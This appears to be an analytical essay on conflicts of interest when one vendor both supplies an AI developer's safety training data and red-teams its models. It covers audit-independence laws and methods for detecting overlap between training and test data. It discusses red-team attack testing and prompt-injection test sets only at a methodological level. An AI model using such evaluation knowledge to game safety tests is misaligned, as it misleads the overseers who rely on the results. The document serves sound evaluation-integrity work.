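Treating customers equally doesn't make a vendor's test independent of the training data it sold them. If Scale sold safety data to five developers and then tested all five models with equal care, it might rank them fairly but report attack success rates that were too low for all five. A model from a sixth developer that bought its data elsewhere could then look worse than the others without being less safe.

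Scale's GSM1k test is some evidence that a data vendor can publish results that big developers won't like. It is a set of new school arithmetic problems similar to those in a well-known public test, and some models scored up to 8% lower on it than on the public test. Some of Meta's Llama models appeared to have overfit the public test, while GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no sign of it. But GSM1k tests arithmetic rather than safety, and Scale published it before Meta became a shareholder.

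In June 2025, the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The same month, Meta paid about $14.3 billion for a nonvoting 49% stake in Scale AI and hired Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead its AI work. Reuters then reported, citing unnamed sources, that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to stop working with the company. Google had planned to spend about $200 million on Scale's data that year. Scale responded that it remained an independent company and would protect its customers' data.

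Scale's customers were reportedly concerned that Meta might learn about their research plans through Scale, not that Scale's tests might be biased. Developers apparently had not objected in the same way when Scale both sold them data and ranked their models. This makes commercial sense because a leaked research plan helps a competitor, while a generous test score mostly misleads people outside the company.

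Google's departure would make a Scale test of a new Google model more independent in one way and less in another. If Google no longer trains on Scale's data, the people who write Scale's attacks are less likely to have written Google's safety examples. But Meta, a Google competitor, owns nearly half of Scale, so Scale could have a reason to be harsh. A Scale test of a Meta model has the opposite problem. Because Meta part-owns Scale and, according to Scale's 2026 job advertisement, works closely with its red team, the test could share writers, guidelines and commercial interests with the training data.

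It is unclear whether Scale's 2025 agreement with the institute is still in force, or whether any developer used it. CAISI still works directly with developers. In November 2025, OpenAI mentioned its work with CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute and named several outside assessors, but not Scale. Scale still offers red teaming to public sector clients, but selling tests to a government agency does not mean the agency has approved Scale as an evaluator.

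### Audits, evaluations and test sets

The laws that define independence mostly deal with audits. In an audit, an outsider examines whether a company has followed its legal duties or its own procedures, and signs a report. The auditor may read records, interview staff and check who can override a safety decision, without attacking a model.

A developer that buys a test set can run the prompts itself, choose the judge and decide whether to publish the result, so the vendor may never give an opinion on whether the model is safe. An outside evaluator, by contrast, tests the model by its own methods and draws a conclusion, but usually doesn't examine the rest of the company.

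One company can do all three, and a rule about one activity doesn't necessarily apply to the others. The table gives my reading of four sets of rules, none of which names training data as a conflict of interest.

| Rule | What it covers | Would selling the developer training data disqualify the tester? |
|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, section 201 | Audits of US public companies' accounts | The rule doesn't apply to AI tests, but by analogy yes, while both contracts are running |
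| EU Code of Practice | Outside evaluations of the most capable models, for developers that signed | Unclear, but more likely if the vendor depends on the developer's business |
| California's AB 1405 | Audits of the controls needed to comply with state law, from 2029 | Probably, if the audit covers safety training |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Yearly audits of large frontier developers, from 2028 | Probably not by itself, although an ownership stake would |

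### The ban on selling other services to audit clients

The U.S. Congress' *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* followed the collapse of Enron, an energy company whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also sold it consulting services. Section 201, as codified in Justia's *2019 US Code*, bars an accounting firm from providing certain services to a public company "contemporaneously with the audit", including bookkeeping, designing financial information systems, and taking over internal audit work. The firm may still sell the company some other services, such as tax advice, if the company's audit committee approves them in advance.

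The ban on auditors keeping their clients' books is a good analogy, although it does not apply to red teaming. An auditor that kept the accounts would be checking its own records, much as a vendor that supplies safety data and then tests the same model would be checking whether its own examples worked.

The word "contemporaneously" would be a weakness if lawmakers copied the rule for AI. A vendor could finish its data contract in March and begin testing in April. It would no longer be selling both services at once, but the model would still have been trained on its workers' examples, and the same workers could write the attacks. A useful version of the rule would have to depend on whether the model being tested was trained on the vendor's data, however long ago the vendor sold it.

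According to Duflo and colleagues, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, also testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't require it. Changing red-team vendors regularly would give a developer new attackers and leave each vendor with less future testing business to protect. But a vendor that kept its data contract would still have that business to protect.

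### The EU's independent external evaluators

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more relevant because it covers tests of models. Signing is voluntary, and developers that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed, but Meta refused. For the most capable models, the code calls for evaluation by independent outsiders as well as by the developer's own staff. Developers can skip the outside evaluation if, for example, the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they have searched for a qualified evaluator and found none.

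The code's qualifications for evaluators include expertise, good information security and a willingness to protect commercial secrets. A large data vendor could meet all of these, perhaps more easily than a university group. But it is difficult to call a vendor independent in any ordinary sense if the developer provides a large part of its revenue. The code has no specific rule against an evaluator whose workers wrote the model's safety data, though, so a vendor with a small data contract could argue that it qualifies.

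A purchased test set doesn't clearly meet the code's request either. If the developer's own staff run the prompts and interpret the results, the evaluation is internal even though a vendor wrote the prompts.

### California's rule against auditing one's own work

California's AB 1405, which became law in September 2026, has the most relevant wording. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) includes its text and earlier drafts. From 2029, anyone who offers, sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" must be on a state register. Being on the register does not mean the state endorses them.

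A registered auditor may not conduct an audit if it has a financial, business or other relationship that "would reasonably be expected to impair" its independence or objectivity. The rule exempts reasonable pay for the audit itself but not pay for training data, so a regulator could treat a large data contract as a conflict even if the audit had nothing to do with the data.

A separate rule bars auditors from evaluating their own work, including any system, process or control that they "materially designed, developed, implemented, or operated for the auditee". Suppose an audit covers how a developer trains its model to refuse requests for help with weapons. A vendor that wrote the harm guidelines and 40% of the training examples would have a weak case that it didn't materially develop that training. It would have a much better case if it had supplied only 200 of 100,000 examples. If the audit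 covers only how the developer reports incidents, it doesn't cover the vendor's safety data, though the rule on business relationships could still apply.

An earlier draft of the law would have barred an auditor that the audited company "had employed" in the previous 12 months. That might have covered a vendor with a data contract, depending on how courts read "employed". In the final law, the 12-month rule covers individuals who worked for the audited company in a role with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. A gig worker who wrote training data through a vendor usually worked for the vendor, so the rule probably wouldn't keep that person off the audit team.

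Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's independence standards instead. No regulator or court has yet interpreted these provisions, and the state agency in charge may add more standards.

AB 1405 barely applies to red-team tests, because a covered audit assesses internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A vendor that sells a developer 5,000 attack prompts isn't making that kind of assessment, so it could sell them without registering, even if it had written all the developer's safety training data.

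### Illinois' yearly audits

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers large frontier developers. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Skadden, they must pay for an independent audit every year from January 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify as large if that is later. The auditor checks whether the developer has met its duties under the act and assesses its internal controls. California instead regulates the people who offer audits.

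Another law firm's summary, Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, reports that neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, though the auditor may charge fees that don't depend on its findings. This rule would clearly stop Scale from auditing Meta, which owns 49% of Scale. It might not stop Scale from auditing Meta's competitor Google, because it covers only financial interests between a developer and its own auditor.

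A data contract is a harder case. "Financial interest" usually means something like shares or a claim on profits, and selling to a large customer gives a supplier neither. On that reading, a vendor could sell a developer $10 million of safety data and also audit that developer. But Skadden notes that audits must follow generally accepted auditing standards, which have their own independence requirements. An auditor applying them strictly might refuse the job.

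The auditor must also have technical expertise in frontier AI safety. Data vendors that run red teams have some of that expertise, and most accounting firms probably have less. If Illinois excluded every company that has sold data to a developer, it could rule out many of the people who know most about attacking models. An accounting firm could hire red-team experts as advisers, but someone would need to check whether those advisers had worked on the developer's training data.

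According to Skadden's summary, the act also requires developers to report the extent of any involvement by third-party evaluators. A developer could presumably meet this requirement by reporting that a vendor tested its model, without adding that the vendor also supplied the training data.

A developer could follow the Illinois rules and still rely on a red-team test from the vendor that supplied its safety training data. For example, its published safety plan might promise red teaming before each release. It buys safety data and attack prompts from one vendor, measures an attack success rate of 2%, and releases the model. In 2028, an auditor with no ties to either company confirms that the red teaming took place as promised, but could have no duty to ask who wrote the prompts. California's law requires a covered audit report to describe material gaps in the evidence, so an auditor who did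 ask could at least record the answer there.

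## How can overlap be detected and reduced?

An auditor who asks who wrote a red-team test needs a way to check the answer, and the developer has most of the evidence because it holds the training data and usually the test prompts. The developer can search for prompts that appear in both sets, see whether software can tell training prompts from test prompts, and compare the model's scores by prompt writer if the vendor records who wrote each prompt. Buying a second test from another source costs more, but it is the only one of these checks that can reveal kinds of attack that the vendor's workers never write.

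### Searching for repeated prompts

A near-duplicate search looks for test prompts that also appear in the training data, perhaps slightly edited. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how one developer does this for training tasks, some of which it bought from vendors. The software breaks each text into overlapping sequences of seven characters. It calculates the Jaccard similarity of two texts, which is the number of distinct sequences that occur in both divided by the number that occur in either. Identical texts score 1. Reflection AI discarded a training item that scored at least 0.95 against another training item, or at least 0.80 if one of the two came from an evaluation.

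A worker can get past this limit by replacing two words in a 200-character prompt. The prompt contains 194 sequences. Replacing one eight-letter word with another changes 14 of them, so the similarity is 180/208 = 0.87 and the search finds the match. Replacing two such words that are far apart lowers the similarity to 166/222 = 0.75, and the prompt counts as new. Reflection AI acknowledges that its method can miss paraphrases, translations, and short questions inside long documents.

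Translating a test can hide almost all of its overlap with training data. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a small safety filter for Russian and English. After training the filter, its developers searched the training data for test prompts. They found overlap with 27.1% of a Russian test of prompt injection, in which attackers slip their own instructions into a chatbot's input, but with only 0.07% of an English translation of the same test.

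Searches also miss overlap when people skip a check or apply it too loosely. The filter's developers had compared another test, Aegis-2.0, with the training data beforehand, but 21.3% of the test's prompts still overlapped, partly because the developers had applied looser rules at some stages than at others. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that 175 of 450 logic questions shared a run of 13 words with the training data. Both sets came from one pool of questions, which the project team had never checked because they had assumed it was used only for testing. A vendor that draws training data and tests from one prompt library could easily make the same mistake.

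Such overlap affects some scores much more than others. In the low-resource language project, removing the affected questions changed scores by 0.7 to 22.2 points. Removing 199 exact matches from Aegis-2.0 changed the filter's F1 score by only 0.0001. A buyer should therefore rescore the model without the repeated prompts before deciding a test is worthless.

To catch paraphrases, developers can compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes a search for exact matches followed by a search for pairs with an embedding similarity between 0.75 and 0.95. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) used embeddings to find candidate pairs and had a language model judge whether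 each training item taught the solution to a test item. They then tested several AI developers' published decontamination methods on the confirmed pairs, and no single method removed more than 6.5% of them.

The same experiments suggest that deleting every duplicate wouldn't be enough. Spiesberger and colleagues trained a model on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. Its accuracy rose by about 20 points on that half and about as much on the half it had never seen. Training on texts that were similar only in topic barely helped. Accuracy on a related test did not change, although the model was close to guessing on that test from the start. Refusals may behave differently from reasoning, but a model trained on a vendor's attacks could similarly improve on the vendor's other attacks without becoming much safer in general.

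The important similarity between two attacks is often the trick they use, which neither character sequences nor embeddings capture well. The retired locksmith and the retired chemist in the earlier example use the same trick but discuss different subjects in different words. A developer could label every attack by tactic as well as topic and compare the labels. Reflection AI does something like this with tasks in which an agent uses a computer terminal. It gives each task up to 460 tags for attributes such as subject, intent and style of instruction, and uses the tags together with embeddings to remove tasks that follow a common template.

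Searching the test for repeated prompts also helps, because repetition lowers the effective sample size, much as having few writers does. *Intent Laundering* (2026) reports that more than 45% of the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used public safety dataset, are nearly identical to another prompt in the set.

### Can software tell the two files apart?

A developer can also train a classifier to predict whether a prompt came from the vendor's training data or its test. For example, the developer could take 1,000 prompts from each, train the classifier on 1,600 of them, and check its predictions on the other 400. If the classifier is right about half the time (45% to 55%, allowing for chance), it has found no difference between the two sets, which would suggest that the test is more of the same material.

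High accuracy is harder to interpret, because it might only reflect that one project ended every prompt with a full stop, or that test prompts mention more recent events. The developer should remove such formatting differences first. It should also keep each writer's prompts together, either all in the 1,600 or all in the 400, because otherwise the classifier may succeed by picking up individual writing styles.

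The classifier's scores are more useful for sorting the test prompts. Suppose a model trained on the vendor's data gives harmful answers to 12 of the vendor's 600 test prompts, or 2%. The developer ranks the prompts by similarity to the training data and finds 1 failure among the 200 most similar, 3 among the middle 200, and 8 among the 200 least similar. This suggests that the low failure rate depends on the prompts' resemblance to the training data. The evidence is weak, though, because there are only 12 failures and the least similar prompts might be harder for any model.

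### Splitting the score by writer

If each test prompt has a code identifying its writer, the developer can compare prompts by people who also wrote training data with prompts by people who didn't. Geva and colleagues made this comparison with exam-style questions, and OpenAI made a similar one between groups of InstructGPT's labellers.

Suppose writers who had worked on the training data wrote half the prompts in the same 600-prompt test. The model fails 3 of their 300 prompts (1%) and 9 of the 300 prompts by new writers (3%). The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.2 to 4.2 points, so chance could explain it. Accounting for similarity among prompts by the same writer would make the interval wider. At failure rates this low, a developer needs thousands of prompts from many writers to measure the effect.

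Like OpenAI's check on its labellers, a split by writer also can't detect habits that all the vendor's workers share.

### Comparing with a test from another source

The developer therefore buys another 600 prompts from a source that supplied no training data. The model gives harmful answers to 45 of them, or 7.5%, which leaves a gap of 5.5 points between the two tests. If every prompt counts as independent evidence, the 95% interval for the gap is about 3.1 to 7.9 points. If each test instead has 30 writers who wrote 20 prompts each, with the correlation of 0.2 assumed earlier, the interval widens to about 0.3 to 10.7 points.

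The outside test may simply be harder. To find out, the developer runs both tests on a control, a comparable model that hasn't been trained on the vendor's data.

| Model | Failures on the vendor's test | Failures on the outside test |
|---|---|---|
| Control, without the vendor's data | 20% | 25% |
| Trained on the vendor's data | 2.0% | 7.5% |
| Reduction in failures | 90% | 70% |

The outside test is somewhat harder, since the control fails it more often. But failures fell by 90% on the vendor's test and by only 70% on the outside one. If outside failures had also fallen by 90%, the trained model would have failed 15 of those prompts instead of 45.

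The reductions are almost the same in percentage points, 18 and 17.5, but the share of failures that remains is three times as high on the outside test (30% against 10%). Comparing points hides this because a failure rate can't go below zero, and the model's rate on the vendor's test is already near zero. Attacks in the style of the outside test succeed almost four times as often as attacks from the vendor's test. The 95% interval for the ratio of remaining shares is about 1.5 to 5.8 if the prompts are independent. With the same correlation within writers, the interval would include 1, meaning no difference.

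*ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) corrects for difficulty with 20 reference models instead of one control. It fits a curve to the models' scores on two tests, then uses the curve to predict a new model's score on one test from its score on the other. In the paper's illustration, a model scores 60% on the comparison test, which implies 37% on the original test. It scores 72%, so the estimated inflation is 35 points. A curve is safer than a single control because the difference in difficulty between two tests may vary between weak and strong models.

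A developer may struggle to find even one suitable control model. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) examined 12 models and 11 public benchmarks, and for nine of the benchmarks every model was recent enough to have seen the questions. The same problem arises when competing developers buy from one vendor, since a rival's model may also have been trained on the vendor's data. If so, it will do unusually well on the vendor's test, and the comparison will understate the effect of the overlap. The most reliable control is a second version of the developer's own model, trained without the vendor's data.

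### What the control must share with the model

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, describe what a control needs when testing whether models that "forecast" past events have memorised the outcomes, a related problem. The control can be weaker or stronger overall than the tested model, because differences in level cancel out, but its performance without memorisation must respond to the test conditions in the same way. They warn of a "weak-control trap", in which a control too weak to show the normal response makes the inflation from memorisation look larger than it is.

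The control in the table may have this weakness. A model that fails 20% of blunt requests may have had very little safety training. Safety training from any vendor might protect a model better against the attacks in the vendor's test than against the subtler ones in the outside test. The 90% and 70% reductions would then reflect a difference between the tests, not an advantage from shared data.

A better control would be the same base model given the same amount of safety training, but with another vendor's data. The developer should test both models with the same filters, settings, judge, and number of tries per prompt. The replacement data must not come from whoever wrote the outside test, or the control will have its own overlap.

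If this better control fails 2.4% of the vendor's test and 9% of the outside one, the ratio is 3.75, the same as for the model under examination. The vendor's data therefore gave no advantage on the vendor's test. If the control fails 8% and 10%, the ratio is only 1.25, which suggests an advantage from using the same vendor for both training data and testing.

### Why a gap doesn't reveal its cause

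Even with a good control, the gap could come from shared writers, from kinds of attack that the vendor's workers never write, or from harm guidelines that let certain answers pass. Zhang and Stadie prove a version of this for forecasting. Without outside information, scores alone are compatible with any amount of memorisation from none up to a calculable maximum. They also describe a misleading gap, in which four of five leading models appeared to have memorised answers even though every question concerned an event after the models' training data ended. The gap arose because the models knew more about the months just before the cutoff.

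A developer can narrow down the explanations by changing one thing at a time. It can have one judge score all 1,200 answers under the same rules, so that differences in the rules can't cause the gap. It can then compare only attacks of the same kind. If the gap disappears within each kind, the vendor's test had the wrong mix of attacks, and the developer needs to buy the missing kinds. If the gap remains, style or difficulty is more likely the cause.

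*Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) pairs each coding task in a public benchmark with a similar task from the same software project that isn't in the benchmark. The paired tasks match on timing, size and complexity, and both sets go through the same filter. The researchers finished the matching before seeing any model's answers. A developer could pair attacks the same way, matching them by hazard, language, length and number of turns.

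A buyer shouldn't make the outside test by rewording the vendor's prompts. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, deliberately trained four models on the exact wording of 100 test questions. Compared with questions the models hadn't seen, accuracy rose by 25 points on those questions and by 19 points on paraphrases of them. Comparing the original wording with the paraphrases would have shown an effect of only 6 points, missing about 76% of the 25-point gain (95% interval 50% to 113%).

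A small gap between a model's scores on the vendor's test and an outside test is also weak evidence that the vendor's test is independent of its training data. In simulations, Opoku and Banahene found that their strict rule for claiming contamination detected a planted ten-point advantage in only 5% to 11% of audits. An outside test that omits the same attacks as the vendor's test will show no gap, however many of the omitted attacks the model can't handle.

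### Separate teams at one vendor

A developer may still prefer to buy training data and tests from one vendor, because that vendor knows the developer's systems or few other vendors have the necessary experts. The developer can then ask the vendor to keep the two projects separate. Each measure below addresses one way a vendor's tests come to resemble its training data.

| Measure | Channel it closes | Main cost | How a buyer can check |
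|---|---|---|---|
| Different writers, labellers and reviewers | The same workers | Fewer people for each project, so a less precise test | Compare worker codes in the two files |
| Separately written harm guidelines | The same rules about harm | A second group of expert authors, and scores that don't match earlier ones | Judge a sample of answers under both sets |
| Separate managers and tools | The same tools and quality checks | Duplicate staff and software | Inspect access logs and each team's list of AI tools |
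| Worker records under pseudonyms | None directly, but the buyer needs them to check the others | Record-keeping and privacy protection | Have an auditor trace a sample of codes to payroll |
| No resale of test prompts | Reused prompts | A higher price, because one customer bears the whole cost | Search later deliveries for planted prompts |
| No training on test failures until the test is retired | Failures that return as training data | A new test for each round | Check dated logs of test runs and training files |

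The comparison only works if each worker has the same code in both projects. A vendor could compute the codes from workers' payment accounts with a secret key, so that the developer can't work out who anyone is. If the vendor issued new codes for each project, the two files would share no codes even if the same 30 people had written both. A developer that doubts the codes could use Geva and colleagues' method to train a classifier to identify the most productive writers in the training data. If the classifier confidently identifies many of them in a test whose writers are supposedly all new, the developer has a reason to send in the auditor.

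Harvey and colleagues trace labelling problems to error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the annotator's identity. New annotators may help with one person's errors or with views tied to a particular background, but ambiguity in the guidelines requires guidelines written by different people. The developer then has to measure how much the new rules alone change the score. If reviewers apply both sets of rules to the same 200 answers and find 4 harmful answers under the training rules and 14 under the test rules, the difference of 10 comes from the rules and not from any change in the model.

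Putting the training and test teams under separate managers makes it harder for the test team to target gaps in the training data. To show the test team where the gaps are without letting it copy prompts, the vendor can give it a table with only the number of training prompts for each hazard, language and tactic. The two teams should also use different AI models to draft and check prompts, since a shared model can make their prompts similar even when the staff are separate.

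A buyer can check for resale by including a few distinctive prompts in its order and looking for them in later purchases from the vendor, but this won't show whether the vendor sold them to someone else. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) tests a method in which the maker of a test rewords its questions to carry a statistical pattern, then looks for traces of that pattern in models trained on them. The method worked on small models deliberately trained on multiple-choice test questions. Rewording might make a carefully written attack less effective, and a buyer would have to guess which competitors' models to examine.

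The rule against training on failures shouldn't stop a developer from fixing a model that explains how to make a nerve agent. Keeping two tests lets a developer fix such failures without distorting its final results. The developer trains on failures from the working test right away and runs the reserved test once, on the finished model. If the reserved test reveals a serious problem, the developer fixes it and retires the test.

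The developers of *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* had used three test sets to make decisions during development, without recording how often, so they ran a fourth, reserved set once on the finished filter and changed nothing afterwards. The filter caught attacks about as well as before, but it wrongly flagged 40 of 71 safe replies (56%), compared with 4% and 19% on two of the earlier sets. The fourth set contains an unusual kind of role-play, so repeated use of the earlier sets may not explain the difference. Even so, the developers wouldn't have seen the problem without a reserved set.

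### Contract terms and data records

Developers can write these measures into their contracts with vendors. A useful contract would bar anyone, including subcontractors, who has ever written, labelled or reviewed safety data for the model from working on its test. The ban on resale should explicitly cover reworded and translated prompts, since a ban on reselling "the prompts" may not include them. The vendor should have to report any exceptions and how many prompts they affect, and the developer should have the right to send an auditor who can see workers' names but may not share them.

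MLCommons owns the AILuminate prompts, and Google limits feeding test results back into training. These are partial precedents for reducing overlap, but neither stops the same person from writing both training data and tests.

Researchers have also designed standard records for datasets. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025) compares several. A datasheet covers why and how people made a dataset, what it contains, and how they distribute and maintain it. Data Statements add the annotators' backgrounds, and BetterBench also covers the annotators' guidelines and scores the answers. Since 2025 the NeurIPS conference has required a checklist and machine-readable details, in a format called Croissant, with each dataset paper.

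These records could give buyers the information they need, but Winata and colleagues found that conferences require them unevenly. ICML and ICLR, two other leading machine learning conferences, required neither checklists nor datasheets for datasets, and reporting on annotators was sparse even where guidelines called for it. The requirements also apply only to researchers who submit papers, so they don't cover vendors filling private orders. Because a datasheet describes only one dataset, a developer that needs to compare two could require a datasheet with each delivery and the same worker codes in both.

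### Scarce experts, shared workers and secrecy

For some hazards there aren't enough experts to staff two teams. If a vendor has 40 people qualified to write attacks about dangerous viruses and toxins, splitting them evenly leaves 20 to write the test, which limits its precision however many prompts they write. Instead, one group could write training data on viruses and test prompts on toxins, while the other does the reverse. Nobody would then write both training data and test prompts on the same subject, but people would still use their favourite tactics in both jobs.

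For a small model such as a safety filter, a developer can use every expert's work for both training and testing. The developer divides the experts into five groups, trains five filters that each leave out one group's work, and tests each filter on the work it left out. Training five versions of a frontier model this way would be far too expensive.

A developer that uses two vendors still needs to check for people who work for both. The vendors' codes for workers will match only if both vendors compute them in the same way from the same information, such as a bank account. The vendors could send the codes to a neutral company that reports only how many people appear in both lists. The comparison can still be useful if there is some overlap. Suppose 20% of the outside prompts come from people who also wrote the training data, and the model fails 2% of those prompts and 7.5% of the rest. The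 outside test would show a failure rate of 6.4%, which is still more than three times the vendor's own result.

Secrecy terms are a bigger obstacle to outsiders than to the developer. Workers who know their projects only by code names can't report that they have written both safety training data and test prompts for the same model, so the vendor has to do the matching. It can do this without revealing anything about its other customers, because it only has to compare work it did on one developer's model. The developer could then publish the result without naming the vendor. For example, it could state in a system card that 6 of the test's 30 writers had also written safety training data for the model, and that those 6 wrote 140 of the test's 600 prompts.
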